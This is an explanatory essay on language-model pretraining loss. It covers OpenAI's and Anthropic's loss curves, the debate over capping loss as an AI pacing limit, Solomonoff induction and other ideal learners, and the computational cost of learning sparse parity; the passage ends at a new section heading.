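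All but one of these figures are below 0.6, the lower bound that Shannon found for readers with 100 characters of context. This doesn't contradict his result, because Chinchilla's models could use about 90 times as much context, and their training data included web pages and computer code, which contain a lot of standard wording. Shannon's figure may also be too high, because people guess imperfectly.

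The figure of 0.54 bits for E is best read as a forecast of the loss that one family of models would approach on one mixture of text. A model's measured loss is an upper bound on the text's entropy, but E isn't, because no model has reached it. E isn't a lower bound either, because a different kind of model might achieve a lower loss.

### OpenAI's measurements on its own code

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series of losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a very large amount of data. He therefore wants developers to track their models' losses and compare them with those of other developers.

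The series covers 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that all of them predicted the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in nats per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

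A Chinese account of the essay, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), lists the main losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The figure for OpenAI's newest unreleased model comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The middle column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the actual next token.

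| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | a run of new results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.732 | 48% | unreleased model, November 2026 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | possible further jump in ability |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the models began solving them one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability had risen by only two percentage points since the loss was 0.80. These models also went through later training, so the lower loss can't be the only cause. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's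 remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's loss of 0.732 on code is less than half of Chinchilla's E, but OpenAI hasn't gone below the irreducible loss. Code is easier to predict than prose because it repeats names and follows strict grammar rules. OpenAI also splits text into different tokens, so the two losses are in different units.

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.732 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about three or four months. It would reach zero in 2031, and since loss can't be negative, the decline has to slow by then, though the series doesn't show at what loss.

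The shape of the curve may not be reliable. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, which could have hidden about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The token change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

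Ord also pointed out that recent models learn from more code, which would improve their predictions of code in particular. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and found that the three losses were closely correlated. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

Anthropic published its own curve in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a series running from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and is much more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The two companies' losses aren't comparable because each company tests on its own code, but neither curve has flattened out.

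For OpenAI's code, we know only that the irreducible loss is no higher than about 0.732. The recent acceleration is mild evidence that it is much lower, since improvements usually get harder to find near a limit. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, so the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

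### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it to set a limit on AI development, as Pachocki had proposed. Under that proposal, companies would agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and would not go past each level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

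Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's own index of overall ability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

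The index belongs to one of the two companies in the dispute, but Ivanov's results with public data support it. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A simple formula based on base-model loss and release date predicted their scores on Epoch AI's ability index well (R² = 0.90). With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open-weight models. If the same were true at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, holding loss constant would at most halve the rate of progress.

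Loss still matters, because a better base model gives later training a better start. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human. Their judgement fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025) had similar losses on OpenAI's chart, despite nearly three years of progress.

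A capable model can have an infinite loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine one that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. The model could still solve any problem whose answer can be written without a Z. Real attempts to manipulate the measure would be less obvious. Kaplan warns that a company could raise a model's measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, without making the model weaker.

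Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss leaves out later training. According to Larsen and colleagues, he also named other problems with his proposal: the floor is unknown, companies are hard to compare, and loss is only weakly connected to practical tests. He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how useful a limit on loss would be than about what loss measures. Kaplan fears that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

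### Why a small difference in loss can matter so much

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are routine. In a mathematical solution, many of them repeat symbols or complete common phrases. Whether the solution works depends on a few tokens, such as those that define x or name the theorem to apply.

Suppose that a solution has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are decisive. Two models predict the 990 routine tokens equally well. One gives each decisive token a probability of 10 percent, which costs it 2.30 nats per token, and the other gives each a probability of 90 percent, which costs 0.11. The difference in average loss is

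10 × (2.30 − 0.11) / 1,000 = 0.022 nats per token.

But the chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right, and so finding the solution, is 1 in 10 billion for the weaker model and 35 percent for the stronger one. The gap in loss between the two models equals OpenAI's average yearly improvement from 2022 to early 2026.

The example is simplified, because real problems have more than one solution and models can notice and correct mistakes. It still shows why removing the last few hundredths of a nat above the floor could require much better reasoning. It could also require very little improvement in reasoning, since a model can lower its loss just as much by learning how programmers at OpenAI name their variables.

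Reinforcement learning works on the decisive steps more directly by rewarding a model for reaching a correct answer, whether or not its wording resembles human writing. This may make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

People are a more familiar example of high ability with high loss. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models on how often they guessed the next token correctly on the first try and, in a separate experiment, on perplexity. People did worse on both than even small models such as Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered to customers. Yet Ada was far worse than an educated adult at solving problems. People have little reason to learn exactly how often each word follows another, which is almost all that a small model learns.

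We therefore can't use human-level loss to predict when a model is about to match people at reasoning. Small models beat people at prediction years before any model could do research in mathematics. A model's distance from the entropy of English is an equally poor guide to how far its reasoning could improve.

### What a floor on loss does limit

No method can bring the average loss on a fixed text, with a fixed amount of context, below the entropy. If the refitted E of 1.82 were the true floor for Chinchilla's text, a successor could improve on Chinchilla by at most 0.16 nats per token, which would lower perplexity from 7.2 to 6.2. Progress on this measure will eventually stop, even if models keep getting better at other things.

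The cost of reaching a given loss is a separate matter. Suppose that a new method makes every parameter and every token ten times as useful. The scaling law becomes

L = E + A/(10N)^a + B/(10D)^b.

A developer can now reach Chinchilla's loss with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, which takes 100 times less compute. Another discovery with the same effect would make the reduction 10,000-fold. Such discoveries must eventually run out, but E is the same in all three versions of the formula and doesn't determine how many are possible.

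A floor on loss doesn't limit the possible efficiency gain either, at least when researchers measure the gain as the extra compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. By the refitted law, the old method would need about 50 times as much compute to halve Chinchilla's avoidable loss and about 400,000 times as much to cut it to a tenth, although the larger cut would lower the loss by only 0.14 nats. If a new kind of model went below the old family's floor, for example by using a longer context, no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

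An agreed limit on loss would have the same gap. Both Lorica and Larsen et al. point out that companies could obey the limit and still look for better training methods. They might learn to reach the permitted loss with a hundredth of the compute without any change in their published losses. Larsen et al. therefore suggest also limiting research on pretraining algorithms, since a company that had saved up better methods could advance very quickly once it broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed.

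## Solomonoff induction and other ideal learners

The entropy of a text limits how well anyone can predict it, but does not determine how much of the text a learner must see to predict it that well. To study how little data could be enough, theorists define ideal learners, which make the best possible use of data, however much computation that takes. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

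### From three coins to all programs

Suppose someone keeps flipping one of three coins without revealing which. The coins land heads 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight of 1/3 on each coin and predicts heads with the weighted average probability, 50 percent. After each flip, it multiplies each coin's weight by that coin's probability of producing the result, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. After three heads, the weights are 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36, and the predicted chance of another head is 68 percent. A weighted average of predictors like this is called a Bayesian mixture.

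If the true coin is the 75 percent one, three heads have a probability of 27/64, which gives a code length of 1.25 bits. The mixture gives them a probability of only 3/16, which gives a code length of 2.42 bits, so the learner needs 1.17 more bits than if it had known the coin. This excess never exceeds log2 3, or 1.58 bits, no matter how many flips there are. The mixture's probability for any sequence is the average of the three coins' probabilities, so it is at least a third of the true coin's probability, and dividing a probability by 3 adds log2 3 bits to the code length.

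The same argument works for any number of sources. If the true source starts with weight w, the total excess is at most log2(1/w) bits.

Solomonoff's mixture contains every source that a computer program can describe. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such shortcut, and fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The complexity of a source is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

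Each source gets a weight of 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe an equivalent way to build the mixture, in which a computer runs random bits as its program and the probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x. Coin flips produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries.

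### The central theorem

For a source with complexity K, the weight is 2^−K, so log2(1/w) is simply K. This gives the main result about Solomonoff induction:

total excess code length ≤ K(source) bits.

This proof is the same as the one for the coins. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum that includes 2^−K times the source's probability, and taking logarithms turns the factor 2^−K into K bits (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). The bound holds for every sequence of any length.

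Solomonoff proved a similar bound on the squared error of each prediction, which is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each symbol, summed over the possible symbols. The expected total squared error over all time is at most about K × ln 2. This follows from the bound on code length, because a prediction's squared error is never more than its expected excess code length in nats.

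Suppose a source has a complexity of 10^6 bits, or 125 kilobytes. The ideal learner's total excess is at most 10^6 bits, or at most 0.001 bits per symbol when averaged over a billion symbols. Its total squared error is at most about 693,000. A formula in Poland and Hutter (2005), *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, implies that its probabilities will be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 69 million symbols on average.

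The theorem doesn't specify when these errors happen. A source might output a billion zeros before its first sentence, and no learner can learn anything about the sentence from the zeros.

### Limits that apply to every learner

Another learner could need much less data than Solomonoff's on a particular source if it happened to start with a high weight on that source, but no learner can do this for all sources at once. Suppose the source is one of 2^k fixed sequences, chosen at random. The probabilities that any learner gives these sequences add up to at most 1, so its average code length is at least k bits.

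Minimax performance is the best performance that any learner can guarantee in the worst case. For example, even the best learner needs about 27,000 flips to tell, with 95 percent accuracy, a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, because the two coins usually produce very similar results.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory gives similar limits for learning from labelled examples. Suppose there are 1,000 species of mushroom, each edible or poisonous with no pattern at all. A learner sees random labelled specimens and must guess the label of any species it hasn't seen. After 1,000 specimens, it has missed about 37 percent of the species and will guess wrong on half of those, for an error rate of about 18 percent. Reducing the error to 5 percent takes about 2,300 specimens. The same limits apply to Solomonoff induction, which needs about 1,000 bits to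 learn the 1,000 labels.

In general, a learner that must have an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples in the worst case. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which every possible combination of labels is consistent with some rule in the class. For the mushrooms, d is 1,000. If all red mushrooms were poisonous and all others edible, a learner that knew colour was what mattered would need only a few examples.

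These limits are proved, and they apply even to methods that nobody has invented yet. They are hard to apply to language because they depend on which possibilities the learner can exclude from the start. A child's genome may exclude many of them, and so can the design of a model, but nobody knows how large the remaining class is.

### How far a real learner is from the ideal

The Chinchilla scaling law makes it possible to estimate the same kind of excess for a real language model. Its data penalty, 410.7/D^0.28, is the extra loss per token that comes from having seen only D tokens. Adding up this penalty over training gives the total excess:

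410.7 × D^0.72 / 0.72.

For Chinchilla's 1.4 × 10^12 tokens, this is 3.2 × 10^11 nats, or about 4.6 × 10^11 bits (57 gigabytes). That is a third of a bit per token. With the refitted constants, the total is about half as large.

The estimate treats the law as describing a single training run, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to the final losses of many separate runs. It also measures the excess relative to a model of the same size with unlimited data, so it leaves out the penalty for having only 70 billion parameters, which would add 1.7 × 10^11 bits.

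Wilson and his co-authors estimate how much structure a model has learned using only the area between its loss curve and its final loss. For Chinchilla, this area is about 1.3 × 10^11 bits. The other 3.3 × 10^11 bits of its total penalty are the 0.235 bits per token that remained at the end of training, multiplied by the number of tokens.

To compare Chinchilla with the ideal learner, we would need to know the complexity of the source that produces human text. The table shows how much the comparison depends on this complexity. The middle column gives the number of tokens after which the ideal learner's average excess must be no higher than Chinchilla's final 0.235 bits.

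| Assumed complexity of the source | Tokens the ideal learner needs, at most | Saving compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 bits | 4.3 × 10^8 | at least 3,300-fold |
| 10^9 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | at least 330-fold |
| 10^10 bits | 4.3 × 10^10 | at least 33-fold |
| 10^11 bits | 4.3 × 10^11 | at least 3.3-fold |
| 10^12 bits | 4.3 × 10^12 | none guaranteed |

No calculation can fill in the right row. A program that produces a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but a shorter program might exist. Lower bounds are even harder to get. By a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Wilson and his co-authors discuss, any given system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string is more complex than that, even though almost all long strings are.

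The theorem guarantees this level of prediction from the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates for a person only if the source can be described in fewer than 47 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. All the facts in human writing surely take more space than that. But people don't need to predict text as well as Chinchilla does, and they also learn from sources other than text.

Chinchilla's excess loss per token falls so slowly that its total excess over D tokens keeps growing, as D^0.72, whereas the ideal learner's total has a fixed limit for any source that a finite program can describe. This difference doesn't prove that Chinchilla learns wastefully. If text keeps introducing new facts without end, as Dębowski's artificial sources do, even an ideal learner's total would keep growing.

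*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) raises a different objection to the comparison. It argues that Solomonoff induction is an ideal only for a trained model predicting a sequence, because the method has no training stage in which it learns from many separate sequences. The calculation above avoids this objection by treating all the training text as one long sequence. This seems reasonable for measuring how well a learner uses data, though it makes the order of the documents part of the problem.

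### Choosing one explanation

Averaging over all explanations takes too much computation, so practical methods usually choose one. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, chooses the explanation with the smallest total of

bits to describe the explanation + bits to describe the data using it.

Minimum description length (MDL) methods choose a more complicated explanation only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than the explanation's extra length. Poland and Hutter point out that training one neural network with a penalty to discourage memorisation, and then using it for prediction, is roughly an MDL method.

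They show how serious this drawback can be with an example, given here with 1,000 equally likely sources. The true source writes 1s forever. Each of the others writes a different number of 1s, from 0 to 998, and then 0s forever.

At the first step, 999 of the 1,000 sources predict a 1, so the mixture gives it a probability of 99.9 percent. The MDL predictor instead compares the single best explanation for each symbol. Only one source predicts a 0, but it is just as simple as any that predicts a 1, so the MDL predictor gives both symbols 50 percent. It repeats this mistake for 999 symbols in a row, which brings its total squared error to about 500, compared with 1.3 for the mixture.

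The mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for MDL is on the order of 1/w. For a source of 10^6 bits, these bounds are about 693,000 and 2^1,000,000. Poland and Hutter prove that the MDL bound can't be improved in general, even for a set of simple coins. With coins, however, most of MDL's total error comes from tiny errors over an enormous number of flips, which they consider tolerable in practice. The ensembles that saved data in Kim and colleagues' experiments are slightly closer to a mixture than a single explanation is.

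Finding the shortest description is too hard for most problems, and settling for a nearly shortest one can lead to wrong predictions. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) proves that a predictor that accepts any description within a fixed percentage of the shortest length can treat a fair coin as biased. For example, describing fair flips as if the coin landed heads 55 percent of the time makes the code only 0.7 percent longer. A learner that tolerates 1 percent may never correct this mistake, because the number of extra bits it accepts grows with the data.

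A learner that only approximates a mixture can go wrong in a similar way. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average total code length is within η bits of the mixture's. On a source of complexity K, its extra squared error can still be on the order of η × 2^K. Suppose a source's opening symbols have a probability of one in a million under the mixture. Replacing the 1,000 predictions after that opening with even odds adds at most 0.001 bits to the average code length, because the opening is so rare. But if the opening occurs and the source then follows a fixed pattern, the predictor accumulates a squared error of 500.

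The weighted average of the extra error over all sources is only on the order of η. A language model could therefore be close to ideal on its training mixture and still learn poorly in an unusual field. Li and Teng suggest that developers can reduce this problem by adding examples of rare but important tasks.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky famously claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He said it might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

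For Solomonoff induction, this is trivially true, because the mixture contains every program from the start, so general relativity is under consideration before the first frame. Its weight after the frames matters more. Suppose a program based on general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one in which things simply accelerate downwards at a constant rate. If both predict the frames equally well, the relativity program still has 2^−1,000 times the other program's weight. A million more frames wouldn't change this ratio unless the two programs predicted different pixels.

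A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that webcam footage of falling apples wouldn't be enough for an ideal learner to infer general relativity. The footage shows apples falling, but not that masses attract each other. The force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 3 × 10^−12 newtons, billions of times weaker than that of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed a heavy ball and a specially built balance to measure such forces in the eighteenth century. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory was even harder to obtain, and included a change in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

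The frames also fit many other explanations. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could attract objects for some reason unrelated to mass. The apple in titotal's essay came from a computer animation whose code included neither theory of gravity.

A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that general relativity is simpler than it looks. Its equations are short once the mathematics of curved space is familiar, and a detailed image contains millions of bits, far more than it takes to write them down. A learner might also reason that apples and grass could exist only in a world with complicated physics. But a program has to predict the pixels, so it must also describe the planet, the apple, the light and the camera. Most of an image's bits are also irrelevant to gravity, and titotal notes that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no useful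 information.

An ideal learner could still learn a lot from a few frames. Titotal accepts that two frames might be enough to suggest that the world has three dimensions and contains solid objects. But the claim about general relativity is probably wrong if "consideration" means giving the theory substantial weight. The central theorem doesn't support the claim, because it only bounds errors in predicting the next frame, and a learner can predict falling apples almost perfectly without knowing why they fall.

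### Objections to the ideal

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the basic argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Suppose a program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can produce. We could then run it and, at each step, write down whichever of 0 and 1 it gives the lower probability as the next bit. A computer can produce the resulting sequence, but the program never predicts it better than a coin flip would. So no program can learn to predict every such sequence, as Solomonoff induction does.

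A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and the approximations converge. But it can't compute how close they are at any given time, because a program that has printed nothing so far might still print something. Stopping the process after a fixed time produces a different predictor, which lacks the guarantee for all sources.

The ideal also depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which we measure a program's length. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter, so a sequence's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the interpreter's length. A difference of 10^7 bits would hardly matter next to Chinchilla's 4.6 × 10^11 bits. But the theory allows a language with all of Wikipedia built in, in which much English text would have very low complexity. Sterkenburg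 notes that the choice of language can make the difference for a particular sequence as large as we like. He also questions whether the preference for short programs explains the method's success, since the proof requires only that every source have some weight above zero.

Another limitation is that powerful predictors can't be simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses Putnam's trick. A program that always outputs the opposite of a predictor's guess is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor gets every term of some simple sequence wrong. Legg also shows that when n exceeds a certain threshold, perhaps about 1,000 bits, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program can learn all these sequences.

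This doesn't rule out a simple learning algorithm for the real world, because only sequences that take an extraordinarily long time to compute require complex predictors. Legg proves that one short predictor can eventually learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, which probably includes anything people would want to predict. But his predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 100 symbols, one prediction would take about 6 × 10^60 steps, far more than the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for all of evolution.

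### Ideal learners with limited time

Leonid Levin described a more practical ideal in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs at once, giving each l-bit program about 2^−l of the total time. If some l-bit program finds the solution in t steps, the search finds it in about 2^l × t steps. As problems get larger, no other method can be faster by more than a constant factor. But for a 100-bit program, about as long as a 12-letter word, that factor is about 10^30.

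Wilson and his co-authors instead ask what a learner with limited computation can find in a dataset. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected code length of the data under that program. This program's length is the data's epiplexity, a measure of its learnable structure. The expected code length is the data's time-bounded entropy.

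The two ideals give very different results for pseudorandom numbers. For a billion bits from a secure generator with a 256-bit starting number, Solomonoff's bound is perhaps a few thousand bits, enough to describe the generator and the starting number. Assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, Wilson and his co-authors prove that such output has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure for learners with realistic time limits. No practical learner can therefore get near Solomonoff's bound on such data, however much its algorithm improves.

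Limited computation can also increase the amount there is to learn. The rules of Go fit in a short program, so an ideal learner could calculate perfect play from them without seeing a game. AlphaZero also started from only the rules, but it had to play millions of games against itself and store what it found in a large network. In Kolmogorov's sense, the network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the training program, but it gives a player with limited time a great deal of usable information.

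Solomonoff's theorem is therefore little help in estimating how much computation better algorithms could save. The ideal learner for Go needs no practice games but needs more computation than anyone will ever have, and some problems can be learned from few examples only with a great deal of computation. The theorem does give some reason to expect that better algorithms could save data, since a source of up to 10^10 bits would allow at least a 33-fold saving over Chinchilla. But that saving is for a learner with unlimited time. A real machine's saving would depend on how much of the structure in human text it could find with the computation available, which the theorem doesn't address.

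## Sparse parity and the computational cost of learning from few examples

Some problems need very few examples but seem to need an enormous amount of computation. The standard case is sparse parity. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp. Ten of the switches control the lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of those ten are up. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, each with the state of the lamp, and has to work out which ten matter. In general, the input is n random bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of k bits whose positions are hidden.

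There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten switches out of 100. Each example rules out half of the remaining wrong choices on average, so 44 examples leave about one wrong choice, and 51 leave less than a 1 percent chance that any wrong choice remains. But testing the choices one by one takes about 10^13 steps. If 20 switches out of 1,000 matter, 138 examples carry enough information, but there are 3.4 × 10^41 choices, more than the number of FLOP in Cotra's estimate for evolution.

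The search is slow because a nearly correct guess predicts no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose a learner has nine of the ten switches right and one wrong. Its prediction fails whenever the switch it missed and the one it wrongly included are in different positions. That happens half the time, so the learner is no more accurate than if it had none of the switches right.

### Learners that see only averages

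A statistical query learner receives averages over all possible examples instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. For instance, it could request an estimate of how often the lamp is on when switch 7 is up.

The cost of learning parity this way follows from a fact about correlations. The only part of a query that can help find the hidden switches is the part that depends on the label, and this amounts to the label's correlation with some function b of the switches. Because different parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions in space. The squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, as the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 do. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ. For any other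 parity, the learner may receive the same answer whichever one it is. Each query therefore eliminates at most about 1/τ² candidates, which gives

number of queries ≥ τ² × number of candidates, roughly.

For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows as n^k. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state the bound in this form in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. With ten hidden switches out of 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, a learner needs about 1.7 × 10^11 queries.

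Gradient descent is close to a learner of this kind. At each step, the training program averages over a batch of examples how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, so each parameter receives the answer to one query. An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B, which makes τ² about 1/B. The bound then becomes

steps × parameters × batch size ≥ number of candidates.

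The left side is the number of parameters times the number of examples processed. If we treat each example like a token, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per example, so multiplying by 6 gives a bound on training compute. For ten switches out of 100, the bound is about 10^14 FLOP, which one V100 chip can perform in a second. For 20 out of 1,000, it is about 2 × 10^42 FLOP. The conversion is approximate because the theorem allows the worst possible errors within the tolerance, while sampling errors are random.

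The query bound also works better for large batches than for small ones, because a gradient from one example isn't averaged and may reveal a lot about that example. Barak and colleagues cite a proof by Abbe and Sandon that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if the gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular design. When the gradients are less accurate, the bound applies to every network design.

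### What happens when networks learn parity

Ordinary networks can learn small parities with an amount of computation not far from the bound. Barak and colleagues tested 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden bits, in batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates succeeded in at least five of 25 attempts, within 100,000 steps. The hardest case, four bits out of 30, has 27,405 possible sets of hidden bits. For larger inputs, the number of steps began to grow faster than the earlier trend, so the experiments don't show that networks stay near the bound as the problem grows.

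In most runs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Training was not a random search, although the sudden drop makes it look like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on a network's starting weights, and much less on which examples it was trained on.

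A calculation for a single neuron shows what happens during the flat period. Suppose the neuron has 101 inputs, each +1 or −1, all with equal weights, and is active when their sum is positive. Four of the inputs determine the label. The gradient for one of these four depends on how well the neuron's activity correlates with the parity of the other three. For an irrelevant input, it depends on the correlation with a parity of five inputs. The neuron computes a majority vote, which correlates slightly more with small parities than with large ones. By the formula that Barak and colleagues use, the two gradients are about 4 × 10^-4 and 1.2 × 10^-5, so a precise enough gradient reveals all four inputs in one step. But even an average over 3 million examples has a random error of about 4 × 10^-4, so picking out the four reliably takes tens of millions of examples, although 22 would contain enough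 information to identify them.

The larger gradient shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1). Multiplying this by the neuron's n weights gives computation that grows as n^k, the same growth as in the query bound. A learner can also use this computation to run more neurons. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a single round of queries is enough to identify the hidden bits, either with one neuron and very precise gradients or with on the order of n^(k−1) neurons and much rougher gradients.

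Proofs about complete training runs have more conditions. For an ordinary two-layer network, Barak and colleagues' proof requires batches of about n^k examples and special starting weights. For an idealised network that multiplies k sums, their proof allows any batch size, but exactly one hidden bit must lie in each of k known groups, and the number of steps may grow as (n/k)^(2k−1). For three hidden bits out of 30, that expression equals 100,000, although there are only 4,060 possible sets of three bits. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient needs about n^(k−1) examples, which is the number implied by the bound for learners that use correlations.

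Removing bad local minima from the loss wouldn't necessarily make parity easier to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped network for the parity of all n bits whose loss has no bad local minima, under a condition on the size of its weights. A path leads downhill even from a half-learned solution, but the start of that path is extremely flat and gets flatter as n grows.

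Recent experiments are still small. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a modified training method meant to shorten grokking, the delay between memorising the training examples and predicting new ones correctly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses parity to study the same delay.

| Experiment | Hidden bits | Candidates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, hardest case | 4 of 30 | 27,405 | batches of 1 to 1,024, at most 100,000 steps |
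| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 2 of 400 | 79,800 | two-layer network, batches of 32 |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 3 of 100 | 161,700 | the same |
| *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* | 4 of 50 | 230,300 | the same |
| *Two Speeds of Learning* | 3 of 40 | 9,880 | 1,000-neuron network and a small transformer |

Even the largest of these searches has 75 million times fewer candidates than the panel with ten hidden switches.

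These counts measure computation, and a network may need far fewer different examples if it sees each one many times. Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn this way from far fewer than n^k examples, after a long period of grokking. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between model size, data, training time and luck, in which more of one can make up for less of another. Wider networks learned from fewer examples because they were more likely to contain a neuron whose starting weights already favoured the right inputs. This resembles Kim and colleagues' results with text.

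### Comparing examples instead of averaging them

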